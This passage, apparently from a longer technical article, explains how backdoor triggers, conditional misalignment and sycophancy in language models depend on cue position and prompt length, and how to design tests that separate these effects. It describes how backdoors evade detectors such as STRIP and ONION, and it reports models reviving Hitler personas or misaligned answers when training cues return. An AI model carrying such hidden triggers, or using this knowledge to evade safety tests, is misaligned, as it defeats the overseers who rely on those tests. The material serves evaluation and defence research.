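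Riché and Warncke mention a related effect of the chat template. If a developer trains with varied system messages and then tests with none, the traits still weaken, because the markers around the system message were constant too. This is similar to an effect of position because it concerns the prompt's layout rather than its words. However, removing a system message is different from moving it, and the experiments don't test the same inoculation prompt in another position.

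### Clean results until the cue returns

A model that has tied a behaviour to a cue will pass any test that leaves the cue out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this in *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They applied several proposed remedies, confirmed that the models looked almost entirely normal on standard questions, and then asked again with cues from the training data.

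| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A bored user is on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on ordinary chats with 20% insecure code | A system message asks for the answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | The same system message | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
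| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | The same system message | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | The user mentions preparing class materials | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing other data with the insecure code seemed to prevent the problem on the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With the Python cue, however, more than a fifth of the answers were misaligned at a much lower share of insecure code.

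Other rows are weaker evidence. The 8.7% is the highest rate among three fish questions that the researchers singled out, and the other two gave 4.3% and 1.4%. The 0.41% after harmless training is about 10 answers out of 2,400, so the harmless training removed nearly all of the conditional behaviour too. GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the teaching cue, so the effect in GPT-4.1 didn't clearly appear in a related model.

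Inoculation prompting gave the largest difference. The researchers mixed 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. When they asked models trained on this data what their name was, using the format of the 90 examples, 31% of the replies were "Hitler". They then trained ten new models with the system message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of these gave the name in at most 1% of replies when tested without a system message. When the researchers restored the training message, the rate was close to 100%. For this question, inoculation had made the behaviour depend on the system message, and more frequent when that message was present than it had been in the original models.

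The trigger also had little to do with the message's meaning. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" still brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but brought the persona back 90% of the time in others. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wordings set off the trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similarly loose triggers in models that learned to associate misbehaviour with an invented token. Prompts that negated the training prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms often still produced the misbehaviour, though this varied widely between training runs.

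*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In experiments with two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a prompt revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly if it put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted the revival less well. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the similar state causes the behaviour to return.

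How developers produce the training data also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same data, the rate was still only 6.3%, so about four fifths of the reduction can't be due to the reasoning text. These results suggest that conditional misalignment may be less common when training methods are closer to those used for deployed models.

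All these experiments vary the content of the cue much more than its position. Dubiński and colleagues put the inoculation prompt back in the system message, where it had been during training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger, likewise compares models with no system message and with the training message restored. Applying these results to position is therefore an inference. A cue in an unfamiliar place may put the model in a less familiar state, and a test could then fail to elicit the behaviour even though the cue is present. This is plausible because moving a phrase in Raghuram and colleagues' grid sometimes removed nearly all its effect. But cues that still work when their meaning is reversed might also still work when moved.

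### Two policies and a label on the first line

Training can also change which conditions produce a behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that make this easy to see. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" on the first line of each multiple-choice science question and defined two conditional policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the policy's name, so a tester can see which one the model is following.

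The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 375 questions, pairing each with both labels and both policies' replies. The model learned to follow Alice about half the time and Bob the other half. They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero.

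The fall makes sense if training changes how often the model follows each policy and leaves the policies themselves alone. Let $w$ be the probability of following Alice:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = w\,\pi_{\text{Alice}}(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{Bob}}(y \mid x)$$

If each policy correctly answers a share $a$ of the questions under its own label, accuracy is $wa$ under label A and $(1-w)a$ under label B. Bob refuses every question with label A, so it earns no reward there. Training therefore pushes $w$ towards 1, which doubles accuracy under A and reduces it to zero under B.

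The idealised mathematics also describes how this happens. Each policy has a score $\eta_i$, a softmax turns the scores into weights $w_i$, and training changes the scores at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6, Bob earns 0 and both have a weight of one half. The average is then 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight.

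Measured accuracy under label A rose by only about half instead of doubling. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their tests, which always took the model's most likely next word and so exaggerated small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run that sampled words at random, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the formula predicts for $a = 0.6$.

Accuracy under the untrained label also fell to zero in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy under label A rose from 46% to 92%. A tester who used only label A would see this improvement but miss the collapse under label B. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. Accuracy improved for each year in turn but stayed at zero for 2027.

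The label was on the first line in both training and testing in every experiment that used one, including those in the appendices. In one control, the researchers replaced the two labels with two kinds of question, about science and about reading passages, and trained Gemma 3 4B on the reading questions. Accuracy on these rose from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on science fell from 37% to zero. This shows that the effect doesn't need an artificial label, but the control didn't test what happens when a label appears in an unusual place.

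The experiments are therefore good evidence that training under one condition can switch off an ability under another. They can't show whether the model learned "the label is A" or "the first line is label A", and the difference could mislead a tester. After training on label A, the model almost always follows Alice, which refuses under label B. If the model failed to recognise label B at the end of a prompt, it might answer the question, and the tester might think the lost ability had returned. If it failed to recognise label A at the end, it might refuse, and the tester might think the training hadn't worked.

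Position could also take the place of the labels. Suppose a model is a mixture of one policy that responds to "cobalt" only in the first message and another that responds only in later ones. Safety training with the word always in the first message would penalise the early policy and could promote the late one. The fire rate might then fall from 90% to 5% in the first message but rise from 35% to 60% in the tenth. A team that tested the word only in the first message would measure the fall correctly but would be wrong to conclude that the behaviour had gone. This scenario is speculative. Barzdukas and colleagues built their mixture deliberately and don't expect natural failures to resemble it closely. Their experiments don't show that ordinary fine-tuning creates policies divided by position.

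### An instruction that moves between turns

Research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give in when a user disagrees, provides a measured example of position distorting a test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark that reports more sycophancy when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards. At the two weaker of the four levels of objection, the two versions also differ in content, since only the early one names the answer the user prefers.

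Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and measured how often models adopted the user's answer. On SycEval's own questions, Llama 3.1 8B did so 12.4 points more often after early objections in the original comparison. Naming an answer added 26.8 points with the timing held constant, while objecting early subtracted 14.4 points when both versions named an answer. These two effects add up to the original difference, so the benchmark's comparison had the wrong sign for the effect of timing in this model. The sign also reversed in two other combinations of model and question type, but not in the two that used Qwen3-4B. Here an effect of content looked like an effect of position, which is the reverse of the mistake with "cobalt" and the blue pigment.

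The researchers then moved an instruction unrelated to the disagreement. Benchmarks often tell a model to reply briefly or with a single letter so that software can grade the reply. This instruction can go in the original question or in the later message with the user's objection. The table shows how much more or less often models gave in when the instruction moved from the objection to the question.

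| Type of question | Model | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-3B | +19.0 points | 0.046 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | −7.8 points | 0.10 |
| Multiple choice | Difference between the two | 26.8 points | 0.0059 |
| Free-form | Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 points | 0.0025 |
| Free-form | Qwen3-4B | +0.7 points | 0.49 |
| Free-form | Difference between the two | 6.1 points | 0.0475 |

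The two models' multiple-choice results have opposite signs, but they come from only 36 questions that both models had first answered correctly. Neither model's result is secure on its own. Across all 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, its change was 14.3 points (p = 0.085). For Qwen3-4B, the paper gives a p-value of 0.10 in some places and 0.017 in another. The claim therefore rests on the difference between the models, which is significant if the correction for multiple tests covers only the main hypotheses (threshold 0.0167) but not if it covers all 41 comparisons (threshold 0.0021).

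The wording of the multiple-choice instruction also changed slightly when it moved. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result because a wording change should have pushed both models in the same direction. That argument isn't conclusive, since two models can react differently to the same wording. The free-form test avoids this problem because it moved an identical sentence. In that test, the instruction's position affected Llama, while an equivalence test showed that any effect on Qwen3-4B was smaller than 4.5 points. The evidence that the effect of position depends on the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses between models.

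The instruction's position may affect sycophancy by changing the length of the reply. In the multiple-choice test, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character long when the instruction was in the objection. When the instruction was in the question, the median was 284 characters, and the model discussed the user's argument before it gave its final answer. Llama gave in slightly less often in the second case, but the difference wasn't significant.

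Moving the instruction can also change the measured gap between two models. With the instruction in the objection, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 33.2% of the time and Qwen3-4B 7.8%, a gap of about 25 points. With the instruction in the question, the figures were 47.5% and 0%, and the gap nearly doubled. Someone using a benchmark with only one of these templates would attribute the whole gap to the models.

### Detectors that change an input's length

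Some methods for finding backdoors add or delete text, which can change whether an input meets a condition on length or position. *MetaBackdoor* tested two of these methods on models that misbehave once an input is long enough.

ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable, because many triggers are words that don't fit their surroundings. A length condition has no such word to delete. Before ONION, the inputs averaged 100 tokens and the backdoor fired on all of them. The most aggressive setting shortened them to an average of 89.9 tokens, and the fire rate fell to 90.5%. Milder settings left an average of 95.8 and 98.4 tokens, with fire rates of 95.8% and 98.9%. *MetaBackdoor* attributes the fall to inputs that became too short to meet the condition, but a tester who looked only at the fire rate might think that ONION had found part of the trigger in some inputs.

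STRIP makes several copies of an input, mixes each with different unrelated text, and checks how much the model's first output token varies. It measures the variation as *entropy*, which is zero when the token is always the same:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Low entropy may indicate a trigger, because a trigger that still works after the mixing should keep producing the same answer, whereas a normal model's answer should change with the added text.

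In the tests, the added text was about 60 tokens long and the backdoor's threshold was 90 tokens. The researchers made 15 copies of each input and averaged the entropy over 50 inputs for each range of lengths.

| Original length in tokens | Approximate length after mixing | Entropy without a backdoor | Entropy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
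| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of the original inputs was long enough to trigger the backdoor. STRIP gave a clear signal for the longer inputs, because the text it added pushed them over the length threshold, but almost no signal for the shortest. Two testers could therefore use the same detector on the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one chose longer inputs.

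The added text can also hide a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs of 65 to 95 tokens. A 70-token input would trigger the misbehaviour, but every mixed copy would be about 130 tokens long and get a normal answer. STRIP would measure normal variation and classify the input as safe. The same could happen with a trigger word that works only at the start of a message, if the detector puts unrelated text before it.

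## How to test a trigger separately from its position

If testers compare a trigger only with other text in the same position, they won't mistake an effect of position for an effect of training or wording. The effect of position itself is harder to measure, because position involves several quantities and no edit to the text changes only one of them.

### One equation and three slopes

Let $p$ be the start offset, $d$ the end distance, $L$ the total length and $k$ the trigger's own length, all in tokens. Then

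$$L = p + d + k$$

Because $k$ is constant for a given trigger, fixing any two of $p$, $d$ and $L$ also fixes the third. Adding 1,000 tokens before "cobalt" raises both $p$ and $L$, and adding them after it raises both $d$ and $L$. Moving the word 1,000 tokens later raises $p$ and lowers $d$.

Statistics can't undo this. Suppose a tester models the log-odds of a German reply as

$$\beta_0 + \beta_p\,p + \beta_d\,d + \beta_L\,L$$

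Adding any number $s$ to $\beta_p$ and $\beta_d$, subtracting it from $\beta_L$, and adding $sk$ to $\beta_0$ changes every prediction by $s(p + d + k - L)$, which is zero. Infinitely many sets of slopes therefore fit the data equally well, and testing more prompts wouldn't help to choose between them.

Researchers who study populations have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* explains how all three can matter: cardiovascular health declines with age, a war raises death rates in a particular period, and people born together share formative experiences. But because year of birth is calendar year minus age, no data can separate steady trends in the three. In *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization*, Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman (2025) generated artificial data from known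 trends. In one case, three non-zero trends cancelled out, leaving the data flat.

Three other methods force a single answer by favouring small or smoothly changing effects, but none of them recovered the true trends in tests where those trends were drawn at random. The common random-effects method tends to flatten the birth-year trend, because birth year covers a wider range than age or calendar year. Total length covers the widest range in a trigger test, so a similar method would probably understate the effect of total length.

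Some combinations of trends don't depend on the choice of $s$. *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* lists these combinations for populations, including the sum of the calendar-year and birth-year trends, called the net drift. For a trigger, the combinations are $\beta_p + \beta_L$, $\beta_d + \beta_L$ and $\beta_p - \beta_d$.

Data can also reveal bends and jumps. If the fire rate drops as soon as the trigger leaves the very start, or once the input passes 4,000 tokens, straight trends in the other quantities can't account for the drop. But this holds only if the effects of the three quantities are additive, which they may not be. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite meaningless lists of words while applying up to 256 replacement rules, such as "lake" to "stone". Doubling the length of the text lowered the log-odds of a correct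 replacement by 1.4 to 1.8 at the start of the answer but barely changed them deep inside it. Kutomanov therefore gave each combination of length and position its own coefficient. The study measured position in the model's answer rather than in the prompt, but effects in a prompt may not be additive either.

There was another hidden equation in the same study. Texts with more distinct words seemed easier for the model, which was hard to explain until Kutomanov noticed that, at a fixed length, more distinct words means fewer repetitions of each. A tester can also accidentally hide the problem by using the logarithms of $p$, $d$ and $L$ in the regression. Software will then report three separate slopes, because the equation doesn't hold for the logarithms. The separation comes from the chosen formula, and a different formula could give different slopes.

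### What matched comparisons leave mixed

Each combination that the data can determine corresponds to a simple comparison between prompts:

| Comparison | What it estimates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, trigger moved later | $\beta_p - \beta_d$ | Being further from the start and being closer to the reply; order relative to other text |
| Same end distance, text added before | $\beta_p + \beta_L$ | Start offset and dilution; the content of the added text |
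| Same start offset, text added after | $\beta_d + \beta_L$ | Distance from the reply and dilution; the content of the added text |

Two models can respond to length and position differently and still be impossible to tell apart by comparing texts. Suppose that in one model only length matters, and each extra 1,000 tokens lowers the log-odds by 1. In the other, length itself has no effect, but the log-odds fall by 1 for every 1,000 tokens before the trigger and by 1 for every 1,000 after it. In both models, adding 1,000 tokens on either side of the trigger lowers the log-odds by 1, and moving the trigger within a prompt of fixed length doesn't change them.

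The sum $\beta_p + \beta_L$ is enough for many purposes, such as finding out whether a trigger still works after 20 pages of pasted text. The separate slopes matter for explaining the effect or predicting what happens when a developer changes how the model handles position.

The tester can also use the table to check whether the slopes are constant. If they are, the effect of adding text before the trigger minus the effect of adding text after it should equal the effect of moving the trigger. If the measured values differ by more than chance would explain, the slopes aren't constant, and the tester needs to report individual cells instead.

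In retrieval tests, position effects clearly change with input length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, put a few relevant sentences first, in the middle or last among distracting text, at seven lengths from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. When the input filled up to half the window, the models did best with the sentences at either end. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start shrank or disappeared, while the advantage of the end stayed about the same. A study at only one length would have found either a U-shape or a simple preference for late text. However, comparing models at the same relative length mixes the effect of the model with that of the number of tokens, because 6% of a 128,000-token window is nearly a full 8,000-token window.

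Padding can also separate the effect of prompt length from that of a count that usually grows with it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) gave models prompts with 3 to 20 named entities to track, then padded the shorter prompts to the length of the 20-entity ones. The number of entities still mattered much more than length. A tester could separate length from the number of turns in the same way.

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) kept the start of the text fixed and changed only where the model had to predict a word. When the prediction came directly after a block of copies of a word, adding copies made the model more likely to predict that word, up to a plateau. When the prediction came inside a new sentence, adding copies first raised the probability and then lowered it in all 13 models. Wang tested ordinary words, not trained triggers. Still, a tester who repeats "cobalt" to strengthen it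 as a trigger should check the effect at the distance from the reply that they care about, because repetition right before the reply may work differently.

### Changing position numbers inside the model

A tester with access to a model's weights can change the position numbers that rotary encoding uses without changing the text. *MetaBackdoor*, for example, used such edits to make short inputs set off a length trigger. But stretching the spacing everywhere changes every distance at once, so moving a single trigger requires a more local edit.

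*Shuffle the Context* (2026) describes a suitable edit, as part of a training method for long inputs. It opens a gap of $y$ in the numbering at a chosen token $s$:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} i & \text{if } i < s \\ i + y & \text{if } i \ge s \end{cases}$$

If the gap comes directly after "cobalt", the word seems $y$ positions further from the reply (its end distance), but its start offset and the number of tokens that share the attention stay the same. An edit to the text that raised the end distance would have to change at least one of these.

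The gap also pushes everything before "cobalt", including the system message, farther from the reply. A good control puts the same gap directly *before* "cobalt". The earlier text is then just as far from the reply, but the trigger stays close to the reply. If the fire rate falls only when the gap comes after the trigger, the likely cause is the rotary distance between the trigger and later text. The control isn't perfect, because it also moves "cobalt" away from the text before it.

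Adding the same constant to every position number is a useful test of the software, but it shows nothing about a trigger because the distances between tokens stay the same. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), such shifts at full precision changed only 40 of 948,000 answers from 21 models with rotary encoding or ALiBi. At lower precision, the ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points of accuracy after a shift of 1,024 positions, apparently because of rounding errors. If a uniform shift noticeably changes a rotary model's fire rate, the tester should look for a similar fault before trusting any other edit.

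These edits change the rotary position numbers but not the order of the tokens, so they don't remove the causal mask's bias towards early text, which Wu and colleagues analysed. If adding a gap in the numbers doesn't affect the behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that moving the trigger in real text wouldn't affect it. Some recent models also mix layer types. Petrowitsch and colleagues built their backdoors on Qwen3.5, which combines full attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Those layers carry information forward in a decaying state, somewhat as Mamba does, and the rotary numbers don't control the decay.

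Unfamiliar position numbers can also worsen a model's output in general. The tester should keep every number within the range used in training, and repeat each edit on prompts without the trigger and on ordinary questions. Users of a closed model usually can't edit position numbers and have to rely on matched comparisons.

### A full design

A grid of start offsets and end distances contains all three matched comparisons. This one uses three of each, and its cells give the total length for a one-token trigger:

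| Tokens before the trigger | 100 after | 2,100 after | 4,100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 2,201 | 4,201 |
| 2,100 | 2,201 | 4,201 | 6,201 |
| 4,100 | 4,201 | 6,201 | 8,201 |

The start offset is constant along each row, and the end distance is constant down each column. The three 4,201-token prompts have the trigger near the start, in the middle and near the end.

Each cell needs three versions of the prompt: one with "cobalt", one with a harmless substitute such as "copper" in the same place, and one with another word of filler there. Comparing "cobalt" with "copper" shows the effect of the trigger. Comparing "copper" with filler shows whether any odd word in that place disturbs the model. A second model trained without the backdoor is an even stricter control. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal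 answers. One of their detection methods ranked the trigger just as high in this control as in the backdoored model, so the method had found a string that the model had learned to recognise, and such a string doesn't necessarily switch on a behaviour.

The cue should also appear at the same kind of break in the text each time, for instance on its own line between two paragraphs. Otherwise, moving the cue from the start to the middle may also make it interrupt a sentence. Its message role and user turn should stay fixed too. To put more text before a cue in the fifth user message, a tester can lengthen the first four messages instead of adding turns.

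The filler should contain no instructions, no German and nothing related to cobalt, but no text is neutral for every model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions about Korean spelling with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or numbered lists. Some models were steady with all of them, while others did much worse with English padding when there were 100 options. A tester who used only one filler could easily mistake such a reaction for an effect of length. Using several fillers, each in every cell, reveals the problem.

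The tester can run the whole grid in two forms. In fresh conversations, all the text is in a single user message. In replayed histories, the tester supplies several turns of messages and replies, with as many tokens before and after the cue as in the fresh version. The supplied replies should be in English and identical in every cell, so that a German reply can't be an imitation of an earlier one. A difference between the two forms at the same $p$ and $d$ points to the conversation's structure or the earlier replies. Live conversations, in which the model writes its own replies, are closer to real use but allow the model to imitate its earlier replies, so they work better as a final check than as the main test.

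McMillan's study of configuration files shows how to test a trigger separately from its position without running every combination of factors. Four file sizes, five positions, three arrangements of files and the presence or absence of a conflicting rule make 120 combinations. McMillan ran 23 of them, plus a baseline without any configuration file. Eleven varied one factor at a time around a common reference point, and the other twelve combined factors. The 23 include every combination of three sizes (100, 250 and 500 lines) and three positions (top, centre and bottom). Each condition had 50 sessions, ten for each of five coding tasks, so no position got easier tasks.

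Models never wrote the required comment on their own, so a separate baseline at every position would have added little. A trigger test needs a fuller baseline, with the substitute for the trigger tested at every combination of position and length, because the false-fire rate can change with either.

McMillan's design also didn't control the variable with the largest effect, which was how many functions the model had already written in the session. Each further function had about 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment, which looks like drift. But compliance partly recovered late in sessions, mostly because the model was then writing more page and layout files, which had high compliance throughout. Replayed histories avoid this confound, since the tester can put the same request after a short history and a long one.

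### A model with a trigger-by-position term

Let $P$ and $D$ be the thousands of tokens added before and after the cue, starting from the cell with 100 on each side. $T$ is 1 for the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is 1 for plain filler and 0 otherwise, which makes the substitute the reference. If $\pi$ is the probability of a German reply, a suitable logistic model is

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \beta_0 + \beta_N N + \beta_P P + \beta_D D + T\,(\beta_T + \gamma_P P + \gamma_D D) + u$$

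The term $u$ is a separate adjustment for each underlying prompt, because some requests draw German replies more easily than others. Total length is deliberately left out because adding text before the cue also makes the prompt longer, and the data can't separate the two effects. $\beta_P$ therefore measures the effect of adding text before the cue, including any effect of the extra length.

The trigger-by-position terms $\gamma_P$ and $\gamma_D$ measure how the trigger's advantage over the substitute, in log-odds, changes with each 1,000 tokens added before and after it, respectively. Suppose $\beta_0 = -4$, $\beta_T = 6.2$, $\gamma_P = -0.1$ and $\gamma_D = -0.8$, with the other coefficients at zero. For a typical prompt, the trigger fires 90% of the time in the shortest cell. The rate falls to 88% with 2,000 more tokens before the trigger, or to 65% with 2,000 more after it instead. Moving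 the trigger 1,000 tokens later at a fixed length raises the log-odds of firing by $\gamma_P - \gamma_D = 0.7$.

The fire rate can change with distance even when $\gamma_D$ is zero. If $\beta_D$ is −0.5, then 2,000 more tokens after the cue lower the log-odds by 1 for both the trigger and the substitute. The fire rate drops from 90% to 77%, while the false-fire rate drops only from 1.8% to 0.7%. The trigger's advantage over the substitute shrinks by 12 percentage points, even though the model has no interaction. A report should therefore give the predicted rates as well as the coefficients.

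The adjustment $u$ also affects the rates. The coefficients describe a prompt of medium difficulty, as Kutomanov points out for a similar model. If the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, a trigger that fires 90% of the time on a medium prompt fires only about 80% of the time on average across all prompts.

Logistic models also fail when every outcome in a group is the same, because the best-fitting coefficient is then infinite. Kutomanov drops such groups, but if a trigger always works in short prompts and never in long ones, dropping them would discard the clearest evidence. Penalised regression keeps the estimates finite, and the raw counts are informative by themselves. For example, if a trigger never fails in 196 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 1.5%.

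### How many trials

To compare two fire rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, each cell needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\big]}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

independent trials. For 90% and 80%, this is $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 196$. Telling 90% from 85% takes 682. Interactions are also more expensive: to show that a drop from 90% to 80% at one length is absent at another, where both rates are 90%, a tester needs about 337 trials in each of the four cells.

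With 196 trials in each of the nine cells and three versions of the cue, the full grid requires 5,292 replies and about 22 million input tokens for one form of conversation. This is practical for a small model. Kutomanov's experiment processed about 8 million input tokens and a similar number of output tokens in under six hours.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but replies to the same prompt are correlated. If a tester samples $m$ replies to each prompt with correlation $\rho$, the required number of replies rises by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each cell needs about 725 replies from 73 prompts. Kutomanov cites an analysis of language-model benchmarks in which related questions made the true standard errors up to three times as large as the naive ones, and offsetting a threefold difference takes nine times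 as much data.

Using the same prompts in every cell reduces the number of prompts needed, because each prompt serves as its own control. In the most favourable case, where every prompt that fails with the trigger early also fails with it late, about 71 prompts are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 80%. With a fixed budget, it is usually best to use many prompts and sample each one once in every cell.

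For complicated designs, testers can simulate data and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. McMillan's simulations accounted for correlations between results from the same session or task. Fifty sessions per condition were ample for detecting a 10-point effect of position but gave only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file size.

A tester should also decide in advance what would count as evidence of no effect. McMillan used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for file size favoured no effect by about ten to one. The position result had no such support, so it was only a failure to find an effect. Alternatively, a tester can name the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, and conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and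 +5 points.

### Random placement in training

Developers who build a model organism can also prevent this problem by placing the trigger at random positions in the training examples. The loss then penalises a rule such as "cobalt at the start", and later tests no longer compare a familiar position with unfamiliar ones.

The substitutes need random positions too. If the trigger "cobalt" appears anywhere but the substitute "copper" appears only at the start, then an odd word in the middle always predicts German. Message length also needs care, because choosing a random word position in each message puts late triggers only in long messages. For example, a start offset of 400 tokens never occurs in a message of 200. It is better to choose $p$ and $d$ separately and add filler to match, as in the test grid.

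Placing the trigger at random positions during training can weaken the behaviour. Raghuram and colleagues found that their trigger phrase, even in its best positions, worked less often after random placement than after training at a fixed edge of the prompt. The model may need more examples, or examples in which only the trigger predicts the reply. Random placement also covers only the message lengths in the training data, so training on messages of up to 1,000 tokens includes no case where 4,000 tokens follow the trigger.

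Longer examples take more compute to train on, but developers may be able to randomise the position numbers instead. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this restored a model's ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. They explain that a model with absolute encodings learns nothing about position numbers that never occur in training. With rotary encoding, a random gap in the numbering would expose the model to larger distances between tokens, but not to the dilution that comes with more text.

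A developer can check whether random placement worked by leaving some positions out of training and testing the trigger there. Random placement alone is the wrong choice for studying how ordinary fine-tuning ties a behaviour to one position, because it removes that dependence. To study it, a developer can train two models on the same prompts and replies, one with the trigger always at the start and the other with it at random positions, and test both on the full grid.
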